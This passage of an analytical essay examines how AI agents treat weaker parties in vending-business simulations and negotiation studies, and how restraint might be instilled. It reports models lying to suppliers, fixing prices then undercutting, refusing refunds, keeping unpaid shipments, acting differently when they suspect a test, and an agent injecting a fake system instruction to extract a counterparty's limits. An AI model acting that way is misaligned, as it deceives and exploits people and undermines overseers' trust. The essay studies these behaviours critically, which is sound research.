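The possibility of a false claim can't excuse Opus 4.6's treatment of Bonnie, because it had already agreed to pay her. A seller can reasonably refuse a false claim, and Opus 4.6's review did refer to "alleged product quality issues", but a policy of paying nobody also refuses honest customers. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer, and Opus 4.7 refunded none.

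In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in one game Opus 5 decided to ignore refund emails because doing so would save money and tokens (the units of text a model processes) and carried no clear penalty. This fits the second half of the working definition, since Opus 5 withheld payment partly because the customers could not enforce a claim.

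The savings were small. If the $655 is a total for the six games, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about $109 a game on refunds, or about 1.5% of its final balance. It still came first. TechFeed gives final balances of roughly $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Fable 5 gave a different reason for not paying a customer. It wrote that this was reasonable "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that belief drove the decision, the model might have paid a real customer.

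### Lying to suppliers and fixing prices

Models in Vending-Bench also lie to suppliers and agree on prices with rivals. Both are misconduct, but neither requires a weaker victim, so they are poor evidence about how a model treats weaker partners.

The most common lie is claiming to have a better deal elsewhere. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. It listed a can of Coca-Cola that had cost it about $1.20 at $0.95. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for sodas but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier but not received. The new supplier matched the false price.

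Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number. Models often misremember prices, and this rule avoids counting such mistakes as lies.

These lies made the buyer look stronger than it was. They did not depend on the supplier being weak, and a supplier could always refuse. Sometimes the model was the weaker side. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run spent over $9,000 on a worthless "membership".

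Keeping goods that a supplier sent by mistake is closer to exploitation, because it depends on the supplier not knowing of the error. The early version of Mythos Preview knowingly kept a duplicate shipment it hadn't paid for, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The standard for judging these cases is the ordinary rule that buyers pay for what they keep.

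Price-fixing can happen between equals. In one July game, every model was buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15, and as soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so GPT-5.6 Sol took its rivals' sales by giving up one cent of its 65-cent profit per bottle.

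When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and asked for a fine or disqualification. It had deceived a rival about as strong as itself by exploiting the rival's trust rather than any need. TechRepublic reports that across all the runs, Opus 5 broke such agreements 11 times, GPT-5.6 Sol twice and Kimi K3 once.

### The record during 2026

The table summarises findings on ten models, roughly in order of testing, from Andon Labs and accounts of its work. The balances are averages from solo runs, and the evidence on rivals comes from Arena games.

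| Model | Average solo balance | Treatment of weaker customers or rivals | Lied to suppliers | Fixed prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Sold at a markup to a rival in need; withheld a promised refund | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Refunded nobody | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Refunded everyone | No | In some games |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Threatened a poorer rival with a price war | None found | Yes, but less often |
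| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Planned to make a rival dependent | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Paid almost no refunds | Yes | In all six Arena games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid $655 in refunds | None found | Yes, then undercut the agreed price |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused refunds | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Sold stock it had promised to withdraw | Yes | No |
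| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Refused most refunds | Yes | No |

Ruthlessness varied between models without a steady trend. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7, but Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier pattern. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time, although Opus 5 had colluded in every Arena game two months earlier. Opus 5.5 still refused refunds, however, so a model can commit less of one kind of misconduct without treating weak customers any better.

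Until September, Andon Labs cited OpenAI's models as its example of good results without misconduct. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers, and GPT-6 Astra never lied. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. There had been some misconduct by earlier models, however. GPT-5.6 Sol made a false promise about the $2.15 price, and GPT-5.5 joined some price cartels, although it refused every invitation in the five Arena games it played against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

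Models can succeed in this simulation without mistreating weaker parties. GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while refunding every customer. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average in September, $15,515, without lying. These results don't show that honesty is more profitable, since GPT-6 Sol lied and came second. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and much less successful, but it also fell for scams, often left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its drinks, which explains its poor results better than its honesty does.

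The reasons models give for behaving well have also changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, declined to collude because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". When Opus 4.8 held back, it mostly wrote about the risk of punishment. Andon Labs interprets this as fear of consequences rather than ethical concern. If that is right, Opus 4.8's restraint offers little protection to customers and rivals who can't punish it.

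Claude World quotes Andon Labs linking the ruthless behaviour to a change in training, from producing helpful assistants to using reinforcement learning to achieve goals. The small model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to make a profit did become less honest. But the Vending-Bench results can't be used to test this explanation for larger models, because they compare finished models that also differ in many other ways.

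### Selected examples and few games

A year of Vending-Bench produces thousands of messages, and Andon Labs publishes a handful of the most striking ones. A single line about "locking him into a dependent relationship" does not show how often the model had such thoughts or how often it had the chance to act on them. The absence of a published example is also weak evidence of good behavior, because five runs contain 15,000 to 30,000 messages and the testers could easily miss a brief threat or a small unpaid refund.

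Counts are more useful than quotations, and the best counts are the refund figures. Hundreds of customers asked Opus 4.7 for refunds and it paid none of them, a result that selective quotation can't produce. There is no comparable count of sales to desperate rivals or of attempts to create dependence. To judge the KitKat case properly, researchers would need to know how many times a rival ran out of stock, what each model charged, and what it charged rivals who had plenty.

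The number of games is also small. The leaderboard averages five runs per model, and the September comparison used six solo runs for each new model and four Arena games. In 24 other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear in about one comparison out of ten.

Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If a model tried to make a rival dependent in one game out of five on average, a set of five games would miss it about a third of the time. The Mythos and Fable 5 cases show that these models can come up with the strategy, but not how common it is. Models without a reported case might still use it.

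The scores are also too imprecise for small differences on the leaderboard to show whether ruthlessness raised a model's score. Opus 5's solo average was only $245 above Opus 4.7's, and Andon Labs gives a margin of error of about $2,100 for Opus 5 alone.

### Does the prompt excuse the behaviour?

The Arena prompt includes a demand for profit, a threat to shut down the losers and the words "do whatever it takes", which seem to invite ruthlessness. Betraying an ally in the board game Diplomacy isn't dishonest, because deception is part of the game, and a model might reasonably assume the same about the simulation.

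The comparison with Diplomacy works better for rivals than for customers. Diplomacy players all know and accept that the others may deceive them. The models in the Arena received similar instructions and knew they were competing, so each had some reason to expect hard dealing from its rivals. Bonnie, who had only bought a chocolate bar, had no such reason. A human manager whose boss said "do whatever it takes" would still owe her a refund, and few people would accept the instruction as an excuse. The developer's rules about third parties may also limit what the model should do for profit.

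The prompt can't be a complete explanation, because models given the same job responded to it so differently. GPT-5.5 refunded all its customers and Opus 4.7 refunded none. An earlier Claude model that ran a real vending machine in Anthropic's office received a similar instruction to do whatever it took, according to Blockworks, but customers talked it into selling goods at a loss. In a later trial at *The Wall Street Journal*, it gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

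But Opus 4.7 might still pay refunds if its prompt merely asked it to run a good business. In Project Deal, a market without a profit prompt, an Opus seller chose not to take advantage of a pleading buyer, but so many other conditions differed that this is only a hint. Researchers could test this by repeating the same simulated year with a neutral prompt, and then with one that asks for profit but tells the model to honour valid refund claims. If a model refuses refunds only under the original prompt, businesses could avoid the problem by changing their instructions. If it also refuses them under the neutral prompt, the problem lies in how the model interprets an ordinary business goal.

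### Models that know it is a test

Many models seem to realise that the business isn't real. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Opus 4.8 wrote that "price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". A model that knows this may treat an unpaid refund as a harmless move in a game, in which case its behaviour would be weak evidence of how it would treat real people.

There are reasons to take the evidence seriously even though Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it under the name "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it do so, which suggests that knowing about the simulation did not remove all its scruples. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend on how easily others could detect the behaviour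 rather than on how much harm it would do.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In a separate experiment in Anthropic's system card, testers asked Mythos Preview to distinguish records of real use from records of evaluations, and it was right 78% of the time. Running a shop is a different task, but if a model had a similar error rate there and cheated only customers it believed were simulated, it would sometimes cheat real ones.

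Good behaviour is just as difficult to interpret. In November 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was taking a test and had read the paper about it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, reports that the model recalled details of the simulation from that paper, including that each product had a reference price, a basic level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. Fable 5.2 suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, thought a customer's complaint was a test question, and wondered whether its trading partners were genuine. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the published description mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands.

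Fable 5.2 also traded timidly. It placed only small orders, didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. If a model in this state pays a customer's refund, it may do so because the customer deserves the money or because it thinks an examiner is checking. The payment looks the same in both cases, but only a model with the first motive would also pay when it believed nobody was watching.

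Restraint is also hard to measure in a timid agent. An agent that orders little stock rarely has any to sell to a desperate rival, and one that distrusts its trading partners is unlikely to build a relationship in which a rival comes to depend on it. A model could therefore finish the year without exploiting anyone because it never became strong enough to do so. To measure restraint, researchers need to count a model's opportunities to exploit others and record what it did with them.

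A model that recognises it is being tested may therefore be more ruthless than it would be in a real shop if it treats the test as a game, or better behaved if it treats it as an exam. Removing every written mention of a test wouldn't solve this, because a model may recognise the test without writing that it does.

Researchers could improve on existing tests by building a simulation that no published paper describes, with different products, rules and kinds of complaint, so that models couldn't rely on what they had read about Vending-Bench. They could also give copies of a model the same refund request at the same point in the year and change only what the prompt suggests about oversight, so that managers review complaints every week in one version and nobody reads them in the other. If the model pays the refund only when managers review complaints, its restraint depends on oversight. If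 it pays in both versions, concern for the customer becomes a better explanation, although the model may still suspect that the researchers are watching.

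## Duties to the client, fairness to the other side, and attempts at restraint

Opus 4.6 owed Bonnie $3.50 because it had promised to pay her. Most weak counterparties have no promise to rely on. Suppose the buyer of the stranded traveller's phone sends a model to negotiate for him, and the model learns about the theft. It could probably buy the phone for $105, just above what the pawnbroker pays. Offering $150 would split the surplus equally but give away $45 of its client's money, while paying $105 would take nearly the whole surplus from someone who has just been robbed.

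### The case for loyalty

The $45 belongs to the client, so an agent that overpays out of sympathy is being generous at his expense. If he wants to pay the traveller more, he can tell the agent. An agent that concedes without telling him also leaves him unable to object, since clients rarely notice a slightly worse price.

The client may also be the weaker side. A model that concedes whenever the other side pleads would serve a tenant badly in an argument with her landlord, because landlords can plead too. Anyone can claim to be in need, and a model can seldom check whether the claim is true. In Project Deal, for example, the agent that begged for a bike was only playing a part.

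Another defence of one-sided advocacy doesn't depend on whose money it is. If each side has a capable representative, the process can produce a fair result without either aiming for one. This defence works well enough for two Opus agents, less well when Opus faces Haiku, and not at all for a customer with no agent.

### The case for restraint

An agent has no more rights than its client. If it would be wrong for the buyer himself to squeeze the traveller, it is also wrong for him to have a model do it. This argument works only if squeezing the traveller is wrong, which anyone who accepts the non-worseness claim will deny.

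Delegation can also remove a restraint that people feel when they decide for themselves. In the experiment by van Dijk and colleagues, prosocial students offered about 45 of 100 chips to a partner whose veto was nearly worthless. A buyer like them might have paid the traveller close to $150 without being asked. If so, an agent that gets the phone for $105 has saved the buyer money but hasn't done what he would have wanted. A loyal agent then has to find out which terms its client would be comfortable with, and the conflict with fairness mostly disappears, except for clients who want the lowest price.

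The number of negotiations also matters. A hard-nosed buyer bargains with one desperate traveller, but a popular model would bargain with thousands and treat them all the same way.

Clients may want other people's agents to show restraint but not choose it for their own. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* mentions a similar problem with self-driving cars. People agree that a car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives, but they don't want to own one that would. Buyers of negotiating agents could easily feel the same way, and a company that sold only considerate agents would then lose customers to one that didn't.

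### What lawyers and brokers owe

Lawyers have long faced this conflict. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adapted, require a lawyer to be committed to the client's interests but don't require the lawyer to press for every possible advantage. The client decides whether to settle. The lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side, although understating what the client would accept usually doesn't count as one. If the other side has no lawyer, the client's lawyer may not pretend to be neutral.

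Under rules like these, the buyer's model could open at $105 and keep quiet about his $200 limit. It would have trouble defending an invented rival offer, like the ones o4-mini made up in the house sale. The rules protect the traveller from being misled but don't set a minimum price, so the comparison with lawyers is a good argument for honest agents but a weak one for fair splits.

Brokers' duties are even more one-sided in the client's favor. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports the Project Swap researchers' point that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. These checks might catch an agent like the iPhone buyer that Stanford HAI describes, which spent far more than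 its client wanted, but they would not protect the seller.

Another important difference from a lawyer is that Claude represented everyone in Project Deal, whereas a lawyer normally can't represent both sides of a contested deal. The company behind a model also has interests of its own. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* summarises a legal dispute over such conflicts of interest. Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a profit-making platform can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replies that the law already governs many people who owe loyalty to more than one party, and that Khan and Pozen confuse a firm's duties with those of its managers.

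### What people expect of a model acting for someone

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* asked representative samples in two countries how a model should divide money on a person's behalf. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated eleven ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game, from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate). About half read that a person had chosen the split, and the rest read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the ratings show what people think others approve of, which may differ from their own views.

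The equal split got the highest rating in both versions. But people rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model had made them, including every split that favoured the dictator. The table shows some of the differences.

| Recipient gets | Change in rating when a model decides |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
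| £10 | +0.07 (could be chance) |

These effects are modest, since neighbouring answers on the scale are 0.67 apart. The researchers emphasise that the penalty was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones, but the penalty for an equal split was almost as large as any other. People considered an equal split most appropriate, yet they still rated a model that chose it lower than a person who did the same, so some of the disapproval must be about delegating the decision at all.

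The second experiment used the ultimatum game with 1,505 people in the US, who rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer. They found it no more acceptable to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person. But they found it more acceptable, by 0.12 to 0.17, to reject an offer of more than half when it came from a model. The researchers conclude that people don't want a model to be too generous with its client's money. People may instead take a very generous offer from a model to be a mistake. When the model was the responder, people judged its rejections much as they judged a person's, which suggests that they accept a model defending its client against a poor offer.

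So people seem to expect a model to stay close to an equal split, far from the 1% that the Mistral model recommended giving a powerless recipient. But the survey is only a rough guide to what the buyer's agent should do, because it concerned strangers dividing a windfall, the clients gave no instructions, and nothing suggested that the recipients were in need. Stated norms may also differ from behaviour. In an earlier experiment cited by the researchers, people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI than when they came from a person, and rejected high offers from an AI less often.

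### What developers and the law require

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, Anthropic says it wants Claude to help society and the people it works with or on behalf of, without being unethical or deceptive. For example, when Claude negotiates for a client, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent that party's interests. The document also ranks ethical behaviour, including honesty, above helpfulness, so Claude should not follow a client's instruction to lie.

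This is close to the lawyers' rules and has the same gap. A Claude agent that truthfully offered the traveller $105 would be honest, but it's unclear whether being "considerate" would require it to offer more.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, framed the rules on honesty mainly as duties to users and developers, and dealt with harm to other people through separate limits. The written rules therefore gave a supplier more protection from Claude's lies than from GPT's. But in Vending-Bench several Claude models lied to suppliers and GPT-5.5 didn't, so a written rule is not enough to predict what a model will do.

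Anthropic appears to be working on more specific rules. Colliander relays a *Financial Times* report from October 2026 that the company has been asking law firms how lawyers push a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, describes the aim as "negotiation norms" for models dealing with each other. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its client, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. One idea is to have the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The details come from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

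A signed document could settle part of the phone case. The buyer could tick a box labelled "pay a fair price even if the seller is desperate", so the agent would no longer have to guess what he wanted. If he left the box empty, he would be responsible for that choice. But whether the seller got a fair price would still depend on the buyer.

The law gives a weaker bargaining partner little protection. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if three conditions hold. The vulnerability must come from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The system must aim to distort the person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

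The traveller would have difficulty meeting any of the three conditions. A stolen purse may not count as a "specific social or economic situation", which the Act illustrates with cases such as extreme poverty. A low offer that she fully understands arguably doesn't distort her behaviour. Getting $45 less than she would from an equal split is probably not significant harm. The ban also protects only natural persons, so it would not cover a company that a stronger agent had made dependent on it. The ban is aimed at cases such as a system that finds people in severe debt and pushes them into ruinous loans.

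### Telling agents to be warm

*Advancing AI Negotiations* describes the largest test of instructions, a competition in which 278 entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that all ran on the now outdated GPT-4o mini. In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each agent faced every other agent in both roles. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and separately for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests), so a prompt could score high on both.

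The researchers then fitted an equation of the form

result = a + b × warmth + c × dominance

They fitted it to all the negotiations, and again to only those that ended in a deal. The table multiplies their estimates by 50 to show the effect of a prompt that scores 50 points higher. Brackets mark effects that could easily be due to chance.

| Exercise | Average result | 50 points warmer, all talks | 50 points warmer, deals only | 50 points more dominant, all talks | 50 points more dominant, deals only |
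|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | (−$1) | (+$0.50) |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | (+26) | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | (−17) | (+10) |

Warmth helped clients because it prevented failed talks. About a third of negotiations in the final round ended without a deal, which earned nothing in the price games and only 500 points in the contract games. When agents did reach a deal, warmer ones usually got somewhat worse terms for their clients.

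Warm agents agreed to terms that were better for the other side. In rental deals, warmth had no clear effect on the joint total, so most of the 90 points that a warm agent gave up must have gone to its counterparty. Across all rental talks, including those that failed, a 50-point increase in warmth raised the joint total by about 520 points. About 226 of these went to the warm agent's client, leaving roughly 300 for the counterparty. By the same subtraction, the counterparty also gained more than the client in the employment talks.

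Warmth therefore raised total gains and helped counterparties in general. The competition can't show whether warmth helps weaker counterparties in particular, because each exercise gave the two sides fixed roles and alternatives. The effects are also small, with the two scores together explaining 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned.

Warmth may matter less when the counterparty is weak. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that someone with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even if the other side is cold or disrespectful. Warmth helps an agent because coldness drives people away. The traveller has too much to lose by walking away, so a profit-seeking agent has little reason to be kind to her.

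A negotiator can also use warmth to take more. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "Therapist 2.0", which was prompted to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value you can out of this deal." It did well at both. An openly ruthless entry called "The Art of the Deal" did badly because its counterparties kept walking away. Both entries might have put people with no alternatives at risk.

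Another entry, "Inject+Voss", came closer to exploitation. It sent its counterparty a message disguised as a system instruction, which asked for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and promised to keep the answers hidden. The counterparty often revealed its limit. If the counterparty later proposed something worse, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?" The fake instruction works only on agents that can't tell an opponent's message from a genuine instruction. It made Inject+Voss one of the best agents at claiming value, but its counterparties' satisfaction ranked among the lowest 12%.

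The competition's scoring rules were an attempt at restraint, because they rewarded the counterparty's satisfaction as well as the agent's own gains. Inject+Voss ranked lower as a result. But the incentive wasn't strong enough to keep entrants from making their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after they saw the preliminary results.

Satisfaction ratings are also a poor way to detect unfair terms. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, the average rating hardly changed with warmth or dominance, even where the terms changed. AI agents gave these ratings, and in a separate check their scores correlated moderately (0.58) with people's. In Project Deal, where people gave the ratings, the scores also did not reflect the difference between Opus and Haiku.

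The results of the overall winner, "NegoMate", suggest that a skilled negotiator can sometimes benefit its counterparty more than a kind one. Its prompt made it analyse both sides' priorities before every negotiation and hide that analysis from the other side. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, created more joint value than 99% of agents, and ranked second in counterparty satisfaction.

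### Telling agents to look after everyone

Project Swap tested an instruction about results, unlike an instruction to be warm, which concerns manner. According to Colliander, 201 Anthropic employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. 凤凰网 adds that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their clients had ranked lower so that every agent could get one.

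This is the most direct evidence of what fairness costs a client, and the cost was small. Fairness also helped people at risk of doing badly, which a warm tone may not do. But only second-hand books were at stake, and the participants were colleagues who might have made the same sacrifice themselves. A client buying a house may be less willing to accept an agent that deliberately settles for less.

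Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its results by about 0.12, six times as much as ruthless instructions did. A weak party may therefore gain more from having a better agent of its own than from facing a kinder one, at least when its weakness is poor representation and not lost time, as in the traveller's case. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the competition study, told the *Financial Times* that capable models could give bargaining skills to people who have never been able to afford a representative. But she said the gap could widen if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

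### A neutral model that hears both sides

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* tested a model that represents neither side. The paper uses "information fiduciary" to mean a third party that both sides can tell private information without the risk that it will be used against them. The study introduced the model after the parties had agreed, following a procedure that the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985.

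The timing is meant to make it safe to be honest. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain hides her deadline while they negotiate the price, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can mention the deadline without paying more. The seller, who may also want a quick sale, can then admit that too.

In January 2026, 344 people recruited online negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. Each earned $3 and could earn up to $3 more for a good agreement. In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the treatment group, GPT-4.1 interviewed each party privately, then proposed a revised agreement. The revision replaced the original only if both accepted it.

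Both parties accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). The table compares the two groups' average ratings on a seven-point scale. An effect size of 0.4 means the averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate.

| Rating | Control | With the neutral model | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.44 |
| Agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.40 |
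| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.38 |
| Thinks the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.26 |
| Agreement is clear and workable | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.03 (could be chance) |

The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it slightly in the other two. It added terms such as a payment date, help with transferring the domain, and guarantees about its ownership. Only 16% of these pairs had included any term besides price in their own agreement, and most of those terms restated the price or who would own the domain.

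So the procedure raises total gains, if people's acceptance is a good guide, but it doesn't correct an unfair price. Because each side has a veto, nobody has to accept something worse than the first deal, but a strong party also never has to give back what it has already won. In the phone case, a neutral model might suggest that the buyer pay in cash at once and let the traveller copy her photographs first. Both changes would help her, but she would still get only $130.

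People nevertheless rated the revised agreements as fairer. The extra terms may have balanced the deal, but people may also have given higher ratings because a polite neutral party had listened to everyone. The control group had no comparable conversation, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also used a single scenario with small stakes and did not score the agreements against each party's interests. An earlier online system that did measure gains had far less success. Of 163 pairs whose first agreement could be improved, 21 reached a better one. But that system made the parties reopen their own negotiation, which many didn't want to do.

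A neutral model could help a weak party more if the parties consulted it before agreeing on a price. It could then suggest a fair price, but the weak party would take a risk by telling it about her deadline, and the strong party would have a reason to refuse mediation.

### Rewarding fair splits

The remaining way to restrain a model is through training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small model for its own share of the surplus, and it became better at taking money from its counterparty and less honest. None of the training experiments described so far rewarded a fair division, but such a reward would favour models that leave the other side a fair share.

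Let s be the fraction of the surplus that the model's client gets, with a reward of zero if there is no deal. A reward of s favours taking everything. Rewarding the two sides' combined gains removes that incentive but, like the neutral go-between, raises total gains without protecting the weaker side. If the two sides bargain only over price, their combined gains are s + (1 − s) = 1 whatever the price is, so the model would learn to close deals but not to divide the surplus in any particular way.

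A reward of s × (1 − s), which is the Nash product from bargaining theory, does protect it. An equal split earns 0.25 and a 90–10 split only 0.09. A developer who thinks that an agent should favour its client somewhat could use

sʷ × (1 − s)¹⁻ʷ

This is highest when s = w. Setting w to 0.6 would teach the model to aim for 60% of the surplus, so the developer would have to decide exactly how much loyalty the model owes a client.

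The calculation requires both sides' reservation prices. A simulation can provide them, but in a real negotiation the model would have to infer them from what people say, and each side would gain by exaggerating. Like the Nash solution, the reward takes each side's alternatives as given, so it would teach the buyer's agent to offer the traveller $150 rather than the $180 she could have expected before the theft. To aim for $180, the model would need training on what the price would have been without the weakness.

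Researchers have made a model more generous without retraining it, by steering its internal features, but only in simple one-shot games with one small model. Any method that makes a model less greedy would also need testing with the client in the weak position. Under each of these rewards, even a very poor deal scores at least as high as no deal, so a model trained only against gentle opponents might give in to the first ruthless one it meets.
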